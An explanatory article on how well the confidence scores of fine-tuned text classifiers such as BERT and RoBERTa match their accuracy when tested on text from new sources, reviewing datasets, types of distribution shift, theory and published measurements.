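# Calibration of fine-tuned text classifiers under domain shift

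## Confidence scores, calibration and the test data

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other. Since about 2018, developers have usually built classifiers by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and training it further on labelled examples of a single task. The resulting classifier attaches a probability to each answer. It is calibrated if those probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% are correct.

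A classifier often has to label text from a source that was not in its training data. For example, one trained on photo captions may have to label telephone transcripts. Researchers call test data from the training source in-domain, and test data from another source with the same task and labels out-of-domain. Accuracy can be lower on out-of-domain data. The classifier's probabilities can also stop matching its accuracy, which is a separate and common failure.

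### From pretrained model to classifier

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model behind much of this research. BERT is an encoder, a network that processes a whole text at once and turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides. The Google team pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens, blanked most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million adjustable parameters. RoBERTa, the other encoder that recurs in the calibration literature, has the same design but was pretrained for longer on more text.

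To classify text, Devlin and colleagues place a special token at the front of every input and treat the encoder's final vector for that token as a summary of the whole input. If the task concerns two sentences, both go in as one sequence with a separator between them. A new classification layer then multiplies the summary vector by a weight matrix with one row per label, which yields one raw score, or logit, per label. BERT-base vectors have 768 entries, so a three-label task adds only 2,304 weights to the model's 110 million. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the computation takes a single forward pass, but that the summary vector discards useful information held in other tokens and earlier layers.

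The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, for example, into probabilities of 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. The classifier predicts the first label with 78.6% confidence. Because confidence is the largest of the probabilities, it cannot drop below 50% with two labels, 33.3% with three or 25% with four.

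Fine-tuning adjusts the new layer and all the encoder's weights together, typically in a few passes over the labelled examples. It tries to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.24 if the first label is correct and 3.24 if the third is correct. There is good reason to hope that this produces accurate probabilities, because the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the labels given the text, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. But the expected loss is an average over the whole data distribution, and a large network fitted to a finite training set is not guaranteed to reach that minimum, so researchers have to measure its calibration.

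### Calibration and expected calibration error

Write Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the correct one and P̂ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The outer probability is taken over texts and labels drawn from some source, so a classifier is calibrated only with respect to a particular data source. A classifier is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence is too low. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated diagnosis, where the system should pass a case to a human doctor whenever its confidence is low. If the system makes a wrong diagnosis at 98% confidence, it doesn't pass the case to a doctor who might have caught the mistake.

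The definition can't be checked directly on a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and almost no two predictions share exactly the same value. The standard workaround is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the accuracy of each bin. A reliability diagram plots those accuracies against confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few predictions.

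Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, use ten bins, and so do Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, and He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*. The bins have equal width: the first takes confidences up to 10%, the second those above 10% and up to 20%, and so on. (Desai and Durrett write "equally-sized", which could mean equal numbers of predictions, but they also report low-confidence bins with very few predictions in them, so equal width must be what they mean.) With *n* predictions in all, and *B*<sub>m</sub> for those in bin *m*,

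$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is the mean confidence there. Take ten invented predictions, seven of them right:

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of predictions | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 52 (wrong), 58 | 55% | 50% | 5 | 2/10 | 1.0 |
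| 70–80% | 72, 75, 78 | 75% | 100% | 25 | 3/10 | 7.5 |
| 90–100% | 93, 95 (wrong), 96, 97, 99 (wrong) | 96% | 60% | 36 | 5/10 | 18.0 |

The other seven bins are empty and add nothing, so the ECE is 26.5 percentage points. Over all ten predictions, mean confidence is 81.5% and accuracy is 70%, a difference of 11.5 points. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute value of each gap, so the underconfidence in the middle row doesn't offset the overconfidence in the other two.

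Ten predictions are far too few to measure ECE reliably. If the answer at 99% had been right, the last row would have contributed 8 points and the total would have been 16.5. Published test sets contain thousands of items, which reduces this kind of noise, though ECE has other weaknesses that appear when accuracy falls.

### The three pairs of datasets

Desai and Durrett grouped six public datasets into three pairs, and He and colleagues later used the same six datasets. In each pair, the classifier is trained only on the first dataset. It is then tested on a held-out part of that dataset and, without further training, on the second dataset.

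| Task | Labels | Training data | In-domain test | Out-of-domain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 3 | SNLI, 549,368 | SNLI, 4,923 | MNLI, 4,907 |
| Paraphrase detection | 2 | QQP, 363,871 | QQP, 20,217 | TwitterPPDB, 5,060 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 choices | SWAG, 73,547 | SWAG, 10,004 | HellaSWAG, 5,021 |

The counts are from Desai and Durrett. They wanted tasks on which accuracy drops substantially across domains, so they left out sentiment analysis, the more familiar test of cross-domain robustness. Their dataset pairs are therefore deliberately hard, and a milder change of source may do less harm. Xiao and colleagues include sentiment analysis, training on film reviews and testing on restaurant reviews. For inference, they train on MNLI and test on SNLI, the reverse of Desai and Durrett, so the two papers' inference results are for different shifts.

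**SNLI to MNLI.** In natural language inference, the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which takes nearly all its premises from captions of Flickr photographs. Crowd workers saw a caption without the photo and were asked to write one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions give "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment. The neutral example describes puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction describes pets sitting on a couch. SNLI contains 570,152 premise-hypothesis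 pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) points out that captions describe what is visible, so they leave out what happened yesterday, what someone believes and what ought to happen. MNLI keeps SNLI's three labels and writing task but draws its premises from ten genres, including phone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report on the September 11 attacks. Its premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. One item from the magazine *Slate* pairs "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Its label is neutral, although one of the four individual judgements printed beside it is entailment.

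An individual annotator's label matches the final one 89.0% of the time in SNLI and 88.7% in MNLI, so the labels are about equally reliable in both corpora. The shift between them is therefore mostly in the text, which makes this the cleanest of the three pairs.

**QQP to TwitterPPDB.** Paraphrase detection labels a pair of texts as having the same meaning or not. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) comes from the question-and-answer site Quora, which wants a single page for each distinct question. In Quora's own example, "What is the most populous state in the USA?" duplicates "Which state in the United States has the most people?" Quora's first sample contained too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, including pairs of questions on similar topics. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (Sharma, Graesser and colleagues, 2019) counted 404,290 labelled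 pairs, 36.9% of them duplicates, and found some of the labels subjective. It is unclear where the labels come from, and *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (2023) found no detailed account from Quora.

The Twitter data come from Lan, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases*. They followed 22 English-language news accounts and paired tweets that linked to the same web page. Six crowd workers judged whether the tweets in each pair were paraphrases, and the majority vote set the label. For example, one original tweet reads "Samsung halts production of its Galaxy Note 7 as battery problems linger". A tweet saying that Samsung had temporarily suspended production counts as a paraphrase, but a joke that unbuilt phones cannot explode does not, even though it has the same link.

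These two datasets differ in more than writing style. Only about a fifth of the pairs in Lan and colleagues' test set are paraphrases, so the label balance shifts too. The labels are also imperfect: in a sample of 300 pairs, an expert confirmed 87.1% of those the crowd had called paraphrases. How Desai and Durrett used the data is also unclear. They describe tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, and their splits add up to 56,787 pairs, about 5,000 more than the 51,524 that Lan and colleagues annotated. They do not explain the difference, so calibration figures on TwitterPPDB deserve more caution than those on MNLI.

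**SWAG to HellaSWAG.** The classifier reads the start of a scene and picks the most plausible of four continuations. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) presents 113,000 such questions, built from consecutive captions of online videos and films. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano." The right continuation has her nervously setting her fingers on the keys, and a wrong one has her sitting on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The right continuation is normally the next caption. A language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong continuations for each scene, and a group of simple classifiers repeatedly removed those that were easy to spot by their style. Crowd workers then checked the rest.

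The four choices change with each scene, unlike fixed categories such as "neutral", so Devlin and colleagues run the encoder four times, once for each pairing of the scene with an ending. A single vector of new weights turns each summary into one logit, and the softmax runs over the four logits. Confidence is still the largest of the resulting probabilities.

For HellaSWAG, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) dropped SWAG's film captions, kept one of its video sources and added how-to articles from the website WikiHow. The 70,000 questions are easy for people, who get 95.6% right. But the wrong endings come from a stronger language model, and the classifier used to filter out the easy ones was BERT-Large, the 340-million-parameter version of BERT. A BERT model fine-tuned on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG is therefore given both unfamiliar text and wrong answers selected because a closely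 related model misclassified them, so a bad score on this pair cannot be attributed to new subject matter alone.

In one HellaSWAG item, a man takes out a bench stone and explains how to sharpen a knife on it. Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT-Large model on HellaSWAG itself, and with 100.0% confidence it chose, from four continuations, the one in which he uses the knife to smooth out the stone.

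## What calibration means when the data change

Whether a calibrated classifier stays calibrated on a new source depends on how that source differs from the old one. Write $p(x, y)$ for the probability that a source yields text *x* with correct label *y*. This equals $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the text times that of the label given the text. It also equals $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, with the roles reversed. Researchers name the kinds of change after the part that moves:

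| Change | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The texts, $p(x)$ | The labelling rule, $p(y \mid x)$ | A spam filter trained on office email receives students' email |
| Label shift | The label frequencies, $p(y)$ | The texts within each label, $p(x \mid y)$ | Spam grows from a tenth of all email to half, but reads as before |
| Concept shift | The labelling rule, $p(y \mid x)$ | Possibly the texts | The company decides that newsletters now count as spam |
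| Unseen classes | The set of labels | Possibly the style of the texts | A program that sorts email into "billing" and "delivery" receives a job application |

The classifier cannot correctly label text from unseen classes. In the other three cases it can, though its probabilities may be miscalibrated.

### Where the dataset pairs fall

The shift between SNLI and MNLI is close to a pure covariate shift. Their label frequencies barely differ, with the most common label covering 34% of SNLI's test pairs and about 36% of MNLI's. The labelling rule also looks stable. All five annotators agreed on 58.3% of the SNLI pairs that went through a second round of labelling, and Williams and colleagues report 58.2% for MNLI.

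A change in the labeling rule can lower accuracy more than a change in the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained BERT-base on SNLI and tested it on MNLI and on SICK, a smaller inference dataset that draws on image and video captions. Accuracy fell from 90.4% on SNLI to 75.5% on MNLI and 56.9% on SICK, even though SICK's text is much closer to SNLI's. They examined some of the errors and found that "contradiction" in SICK seems to apply only to something nearer to strict logical contradiction. SICK's sentence pairs also come from an automatic procedure, so the labeling rule may not explain the whole drop.

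Some concept shift is also possible between SNLI and MNLI. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they don't. SNLI resolves this ambiguity by tying both sentences to one photo. MNLI's instructions refer to "the situation or event in the line", which largely resolves it for a news report but helps less with a line of a letter that describes no event.

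Quora and Twitter differ in texts and in label frequencies, and the second difference alone would upset a calibrated classifier. Suppose it correctly gives a Quora pair an 80% chance of being a paraphrase, which is odds of 4 to 1. Paraphrases make up 36.9% of the Quora pairs and 19.5% of Lan and colleagues' test set. If nothing else changed, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.195/0.805}{0.369/0.631} \approx 0.41,$$

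which brings the true probability down to 62%. A pair with an 80% chance of *not* being a paraphrase would go up to 91%. So this label shift makes the classifier overconfident when it answers "paraphrase" and underconfident when it answers "not a paraphrase".

The labelling rules may differ too. According to *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* (2023), Quora's labels record whether one question is a rephrasing of the other. Lan and colleagues asked workers to pick, from ten tweets, those with the same meaning as an original. In 100 of the resulting paraphrase pairs, they counted an average of 0.79 elaborations, places where one tweet gives information that the other lacks. An extra detail in a question can call for a different answer, so Quora may well have been stricter. If Desai and Durrett did treat tweets as paraphrases whenever they share a link, as they report, the concept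 shift is large, because a shared link is a poor indication that two tweets mean the same thing.

### Is HellaSWAG a natural shift?

The shift from SWAG to HellaSWAG is nominally a covariate shift, since the task is still to find the ending that really follows, but the new inputs were produced in an unusual way. If a test set kept only the items that a given classifier gets wrong, the classifier's accuracy would be zero at every level of confidence, however well calibrated it was before. That result would reflect how the items were selected rather than new subject matter. HellaSWAG is a milder version of this, because the filter was a BERT-Large model and the models under test are closely related to it.

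The difficulty of the dataset depends heavily on the model used as the filter. When Zellers and colleagues filtered wrong endings for WikiHow articles with BERT-Large, that model's accuracy settled at about 40%, but it scored 63% on the same kind of articles when they filtered with the smaller BERT-base.

The training data also contribute. BERT-Large picks the right ending 74.8% of the time when given only SWAG's four endings, without the scene, compared with 86.7% when given everything. Evidently it learns to recognise machine-written endings by their style, and HellaSWAG's better text generator removes most of that cue. After training on SWAG, BERT-Large scores 34.6% on HellaSWAG and 28% on the WikiHow part, where guessing would score 25%. Models trained on HellaSWAG, however, reach 69% on SWAG's film captions, which are also new to them, so unfamiliar subject matter alone doesn't have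 to reduce a model to guessing.

The choice of SWAG and HellaSWAG as a pair can be defended. Zellers and colleagues also filtered SWAG, though with simpler classifiers, so both datasets are selected. HellaSWAG is also hard for models that had no part in the filtering. An older network without BERT's pretraining scored 59% when trained and tested on SWAG, but 33.3% when trained and tested on HellaSWAG. Bad labels do not explain the low scores either. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had a language model check all 10,042 HellaSWAG validation items, and it flagged a wrong best answer in 1.1% and several correct answers in 8.0%.

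But the same audit found implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of the items, and a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters chose the correct ending about 62% of the time with the scene removed. A newer model can often rule out the wrong endings that BERT chose. HellaSWAG is best treated as a stress test for models of BERT's generation. We can use it to study what happens to confidence when accuracy collapses, but it is a poor guide to the effects of an ordinary change of source.

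### Two targets for out-of-domain confidence

Desai and Durrett want a classifier's confidence to match its accuracy on every source. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, want this only for in-domain data. For data that belong to none of the *K* training classes, they train the classifier towards giving every class the same probability, 1/*K*.

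For unseen classes, the same output best meets both demands: equal probabilities for every known class. One of Kong and colleagues' classifiers sorts newsgroup posts into 15 categories and then receives posts from five others. Every answer is wrong, so its confidence would have to be zero to match its accuracy. The largest of 15 probabilities can't be lower than 1/15, or 6.7%, and it reaches that value only when all 15 are equal, so the uniform output is as close to calibrated as the classifier can get.

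The conflict appears when the text changes but the set of labels stays the same. Kong and colleagues introduce their target for test data that "significantly differ from the training data", which on a broad reading includes MNLI. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports that a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI labels 77.9% of MNLI pairs correctly. If the model kept those answers but lowered its confidence to just above a third, it would be underconfident by almost 45 points. In one of the paper's sentiment experiments, accuracy even rises, from 93.8% on film reviews from the training source to 94.4% on Yelp's business reviews, so the classifier should be more confident on Yelp. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) suggests that accuracy rises because Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues to the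 writer's opinion.

There are better ways to warn about unfamiliar text than the uniform output, which a cautious developer might still prefer because nobody knows the accuracy on a new source in advance. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares RoBERTa's confidence with scores from a separate language model, GPT-2, fitted to the training texts to rate how surprising a new text is. Given one random SNLI pair and one random MNLI pair, GPT-2 rates the MNLI pair as more surprising 96.7% of the time, whereas RoBERTa's confidence is lower on the MNLI pair only 75.6% of the time. For film reviews and Yelp, the figures are 98.7% and 57.5%. Chance would give 50%. A system can report both how unusual the text is and how likely the answer is to be right, so confidence should match accuracy as long as the right label is among the options.

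### Why in-domain calibration is no guarantee

Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to two groups of texts. It is right on 90% of the first group and on 70% of the second. If the test data contain equal numbers of both, overall accuracy is 80% and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. On a new source, 10% of the texts come from the first group and 90% from the second, so accuracy is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.72.$$

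The classifier is now overconfident by 8 points. If the proportions were swapped, accuracy would be 88% and the classifier would be underconfident by 8 points. The classifier, the labelling rule and the accuracy within each group have not changed. A larger in-domain test set would not have revealed the problem, because the in-domain ECE is zero. The two groups' calibration errors cancel only while the mix stays the same. Accuracy on a third kind of text, absent from the training source, could be anything.

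Without further assumptions, no method can reliably repair calibration using only unlabelled texts from the new source. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with a small example in which the new source consists of a single text, repeated, with two possible labels. The label could be positive a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method must output the same probability in both, and in at least one of them it will be wrong by 25 percentage points or more.

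Unchanged accuracy does not show that a model is still calibrated either. In another of their examples, a model scores half of its answers at 25% and half at 75%, and on the original source these scores match the share of answers that are correct. On the new source, 75% of the answers scored at 25% are correct, but only 25% of those scored at 75% are. Accuracy is 50% on both sources, while the calibration error rises from zero to 50 points.

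### When calibration does carry over

The two-group example points to one remedy, which is to require calibration within each group as well as overall. Computer scientists call this multicalibration. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, describe a version in which weights take the place of fixed groups. Adapted to confidence, with *C* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it requires

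$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w(X)\,(C - \hat{P}) \mid \hat{P} = p\,\bigr] = 0$$

for every confidence *p* and every weighting *w* in some chosen family. They cite a result by Kim and colleagues: under covariate shift, calibration carries over if the family includes the ratio of the new source's $p(x)$ to the old one's. In the example, the first group's share drops from 50% to 10%, a ratio of 0.2, and the second group's rises from 50% to 90%, a ratio of 1.8. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 = −0.08, which is exactly the 8 points of overconfidence.

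A classifier that gave the true probability of each label for every text would pass this test for any weighting of the texts. Real classifiers don't, so the developer has to guess which ratios will matter. The ratio must also exist, which requires the kinds of text in the new source to occur at least occasionally in the old one. This looks doubtful for text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that a simple classifier that only counts words can tell SNLI from MNLI almost perfectly. Afrin and Shihab got the same result for eight tasks ranging from mathematics to summarisation, so methods that reweight source data have few suitable texts to reweight.

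Still, differences in vocabulary may exaggerate the problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that BERT-base loses 14.9 points of accuracy when it is trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, but only 3.6 in the reverse direction. Word counts separate the two datasets equally well whichever one is used for training. A more likely explanation, which they also raise, is that SNLI's captions are simpler sentences, and a model trained on MNLI's wide range of text has probably seen similar ones. Broad training data can therefore overlap with a new domain in ways that word counts miss.

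If only the label frequencies change, and the new ones are known, Bayes' rule restores calibration, as in the Quora calculation. The first condition is hard to meet. Afrin and Shihab tried a correction that estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled data. It helped in a simulation where they changed only the label frequencies, but on real changes of task it left probabilities less accurate than no adjustment in 49% of cases. No classifier can be robust to every label shift. Wu and colleagues point out that if the weights on source examples can equal their labels, the reweighted source contains only positive examples, and a calibrated classifier would have to know every label with certainty.

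Wald and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization*, train a classifier on several sources and require it to be calibrated on each one separately. If the two groups in the example were two sources, their accuracies of 90% and 70% would show that the classifier fails this requirement. As Wu and colleagues summarise the theorem, calibration on all the sources is equivalent to invariance, which here means that a prediction of 80% means the same thing on every source and no source would gain from its own correction of the probabilities. Such a classifier is also calibrated on any mixture of its training sources. Extending the guarantee to a new source outside those mixtures requires assuming that it differs from the training sources in the ways they already differ from each other. In experiments on four datasets with naturally occurring shifts and one of artificially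 coloured digits, Wald and colleagues found that training or tuning for calibration across sources improved performance on unseen ones.

This is probably the most practical condition, because a developer can check it with labelled data they already have. It requires data from more than one source, though, and SNLI draws only on photo captions. MNLI would suit it better because five of its ten genres appear in the training data and the other five appear only in the development and test sets.

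## How fine-tuned models score on shifted text

Two studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions about BERT's calibration. Desai and Durrett found that fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models were well calibrated on the training source and, on most shifted data, better calibrated than older networks. Kong and colleagues found BERT much worse calibrated than a small convolutional network. Both teams then corrected the probabilities, but these findings are about the uncorrected ones.

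### BERT and RoBERTa on three shifts

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SNLI, QQP and SWAG, with at most three passes through each training set. For comparison, they trained two older and much smaller networks, the Decomposable Attention model (DA), with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM, with 4 million. Both use GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which each word has one vector regardless of context, so they start with some information about word meanings but no pretraining on whole sentences. The figures are averages over five training runs.

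| Shift | Model | ECE in-domain (points) | ECE out-of-domain (points) | Accuracy in-domain (%) | Accuracy out-of-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3.62 | 91.23 | 78.79 |
| | BERT | 2.54 | 7.03 | 90.04 | 73.52 |
| | ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 88.32 | 60.91 |
| | DA | 1.02 | 8.79 | 84.63 | 57.12 |
| QQP to TwitterPPDB | RoBERTa | 2.33 | 9.55 | 91.11 | 86.72 |
| | BERT | 2.71 | 8.51 | 90.27 | 87.63 |
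| | ESIM | 3.65 | 8.38 | 87.75 | 84.00 |
| | DA | 3.37 | 9.79 | 85.85 | 83.36 |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 1.76 | 11.93 | 82.45 | 41.68 |
| | BERT | 2.49 | 12.62 | 79.40 | 34.48 |
| | ESIM | 7.01 | 19.57 | 52.09 | 32.08 |
| | DA | 5.98 | 40.37 | 46.80 | 32.48 |

BERT and RoBERTa have calibration errors of 1.8 to 2.7 points on text from their training source. On a new source, the error ranges from 3.6 points for RoBERTa on MNLI to 12.6 for BERT on HellaSWAG. The paper's headline claim is that out-of-domain error is up to 3.5 times lower than the baselines', which matches the gap between RoBERTa and ESIM on MNLI.

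These numbers also limit how confident the models could have been, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. RoBERTa's mean confidence must have been at least 80.7% on SWAG and at most 53.6% on HellaSWAG. It was therefore at least 27 points lower on the harder data, while accuracy was 41 points lower. DA did far worse. Its ECE of 40 points at an accuracy of 32% is possible only if it gave many wrong answers with high confidence.

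Desai and Durrett attribute the difference to pretraining. The comparison with DA and ESIM is weak evidence for this, since those networks also differ from BERT in design, size and accuracy. Comparing RoBERTa with BERT is a better test, because the two differ mainly in how much pretraining they had. RoBERTa's ECE is lower in five of the six comparisons. Similarly, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that image classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models are substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch.

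The exception is TwitterPPDB, where ESIM has a slightly lower error than either pretrained model and RoBERTa does worse than BERT. The change in label frequencies may explain this, because more pretraining on unlabelled text wouldn't teach a classifier that paraphrases are rarer on Twitter than on Quora. The doubts about how the Twitter labels were produced also apply here.

The decimals in the table suggest more precision than the experiment had. Desai and Durrett cut each public development set into two halves, used one for testing, and published the other half's results in an appendix:

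| Model and data | ECE, test half | ECE, other half | Accuracy, test half | Accuracy, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on MNLI | 7.03 | 8.18 | 73.52 | 74.04 |
| RoBERTa on MNLI | 3.62 | 1.41 | 78.79 | 79.17 |
| BERT on HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 2.24 | 34.48 | 38.01 |
| RoBERTa on HellaSWAG | 11.93 | 5.71 | 41.68 | 59.03 |

On the other half, RoBERTa's error rises only from 1.18 on SNLI to 1.41 on MNLI. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's accuracy differs by 17 points between the two halves, although random halves of 5,021 questions each should agree to within two or three points. The paper doesn't discuss this gap. The cause may be that the halves contain different shares of video captions and WikiHow articles, since models trained on SWAG do worse on the WikiHow part. Whatever the cause, the HellaSWAG error of about 12 points comes from one half of the data, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed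 property of BERT or RoBERTa.

### Why BERT did badly on newsgroup posts

Kong and colleagues trained BERT and the convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, to sort posts into 15 of the categories in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. On test posts from the same 15 categories, BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5 points against 4.0 for the smaller convolutional network. They attribute this to BERT's size, because a model with so many parameters can easily overfit a limited set of labelled examples and become overconfident.

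Model size alone can't explain the difference, because Desai and Durrett measured in-domain calibration errors of about 2.5 points with a BERT model of the same size. The experiments differ in several ways, including their tasks. Kong and colleagues tested BERT on six classification tasks drawn from newsgroups, scientific articles (Web of Science) and questions on Yahoo Answers.

| | Desai and Durrett | Kong and colleagues |
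|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 73,547 to 549,368 | 7,010 to 22,552 |
| Labels or choices | 2 to 4 | 8 to 134 |
| Maximum passes through the data | 3 | 10 (5 for Yahoo) |
| BERT's in-domain accuracy | 79.4% to 90.3% | 71.9% to 87.4% |
| BERT's in-domain ECE | 2.5 to 2.7 | 6.7 to 11.6 |

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that having more labels doesn't explain higher calibration error. BERT's error is 6.7 points on the scientific articles, which have 134 labels, and 10.5 points on the Yahoo questions, which have ten.

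The amount of training data is a more plausible explanation. The newsgroup classifier had fewer than 500 posts per category, whereas SNLI provides more than 180,000 sentence pairs per label. The classifier also trained on each post up to ten times, giving it more opportunity to memorise the posts and push its confidence on them towards 100%. But error didn't consistently fall with more training data across the six tasks. The Yahoo classifier had 20,000 examples and only five passes, and its error was still larger than that of the newsgroup classifier, which had 7,010 posts. Few examples and many passes are the most likely explanation for the gap between the studies, but neither team tested this by varying the amount of data or the length of training while holding the rest fixed.

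The choice of baseline makes the conflict look larger than it is. On SNLI, Desai and Durrett also found the small networks better calibrated than BERT on the training source, by more than a point. BERT is better calibrated on QQP, and by a wider margin on SWAG, where DA and ESIM answer only about half the questions correctly. A pretrained model is therefore not always better calibrated in-domain than a small network.

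The newsgroup study doesn't contradict the out-of-domain columns either. Its "out-of-distribution" texts belong to classes absent from the training data, so it doesn't measure calibration on a new source with the same labels.

### Five encoders compared

In 2022, Xiao and colleagues widened the comparison to five encoders of similar size: BERT and RoBERTa again, plus DeBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA. DeBERTa refines RoBERTa. XLNet is pretrained to predict words in shuffled order, and ELECTRA to spot words that a second model has swapped into a text.

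They fine-tuned each encoder on IMDb film reviews and tested it on Yelp restaurant reviews, then did the same with MNLI and SNLI, and with SWAG and HellaSWAG. They ran every combination six times, for up to five passes, and chose a separate learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) for each pairing of encoder and dataset, which makes the comparison fairer than using one fixed setting for all tasks. The shifts are also more varied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found with BERT that accuracy is higher going from MNLI to SNLI than in the other direction, and the encoders also predict well on Yelp, so HellaSWAG is the only very hard test of the three.

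All five encoders were worse calibrated out of domain than in domain. BERT had the highest in-domain calibration error on all three tasks. The ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks and domains, and the one clear exception was XLNet, whose error rose the most under shift. ELECTRA had the lowest error, or close to it, on every task in both settings, so Xiao and colleagues recommended it.

Their explanations are guesses, as they partly acknowledge. They suggest that more pretraining text improves calibration, since BERT had 16 gigabytes and XLNet, ELECTRA and RoBERTa each had 161. The amount of text can't explain XLNet's trouble on new sources, because ELECTRA had just as much, so they suggest that XLNet's shuffled word order is responsible. They attribute ELECTRA's success to a pretraining task that uses every word of a text, whereas BERT learns only from the words selected for prediction.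 Testing any of this would require pretraining encoders that differ in just one respect, which they could not afford to do.

Higher accuracy could also explain part of ELECTRA's better calibration. ELECTRA made the fewest mistakes, and across the models tested, those with higher out-of-domain error rates tended to have higher ECE.

### Measurements from 2026

The encoders in these studies date from 2018 to 2020. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a wider range of text. They fine-tuned two encoders to label social-media posts and comments as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten datasets in five languages. They tested each fine-tuned model on the dataset it was trained on and on the others. Both encoders derive from XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, and had already been trained to recognise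 emotions, the tabularisai model on synthetic text and XLM-EMO on real posts. XLM-EMO's earlier training had included two of the ten datasets, so they used it with only the other eight.

| Encoder | Macro-F1, own dataset | Macro-F1, other datasets | ECE, own dataset | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai | 71.7 | 55.3 | 12.9 | 22.6 |
| XLM-EMO | 69.0 | 59.6 | 13.4 | 19.5 |

Macro-F1 measures correctness and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. The models were overconfident, and their error on other datasets was at least about twice BERT's on MNLI or TwitterPPDB.

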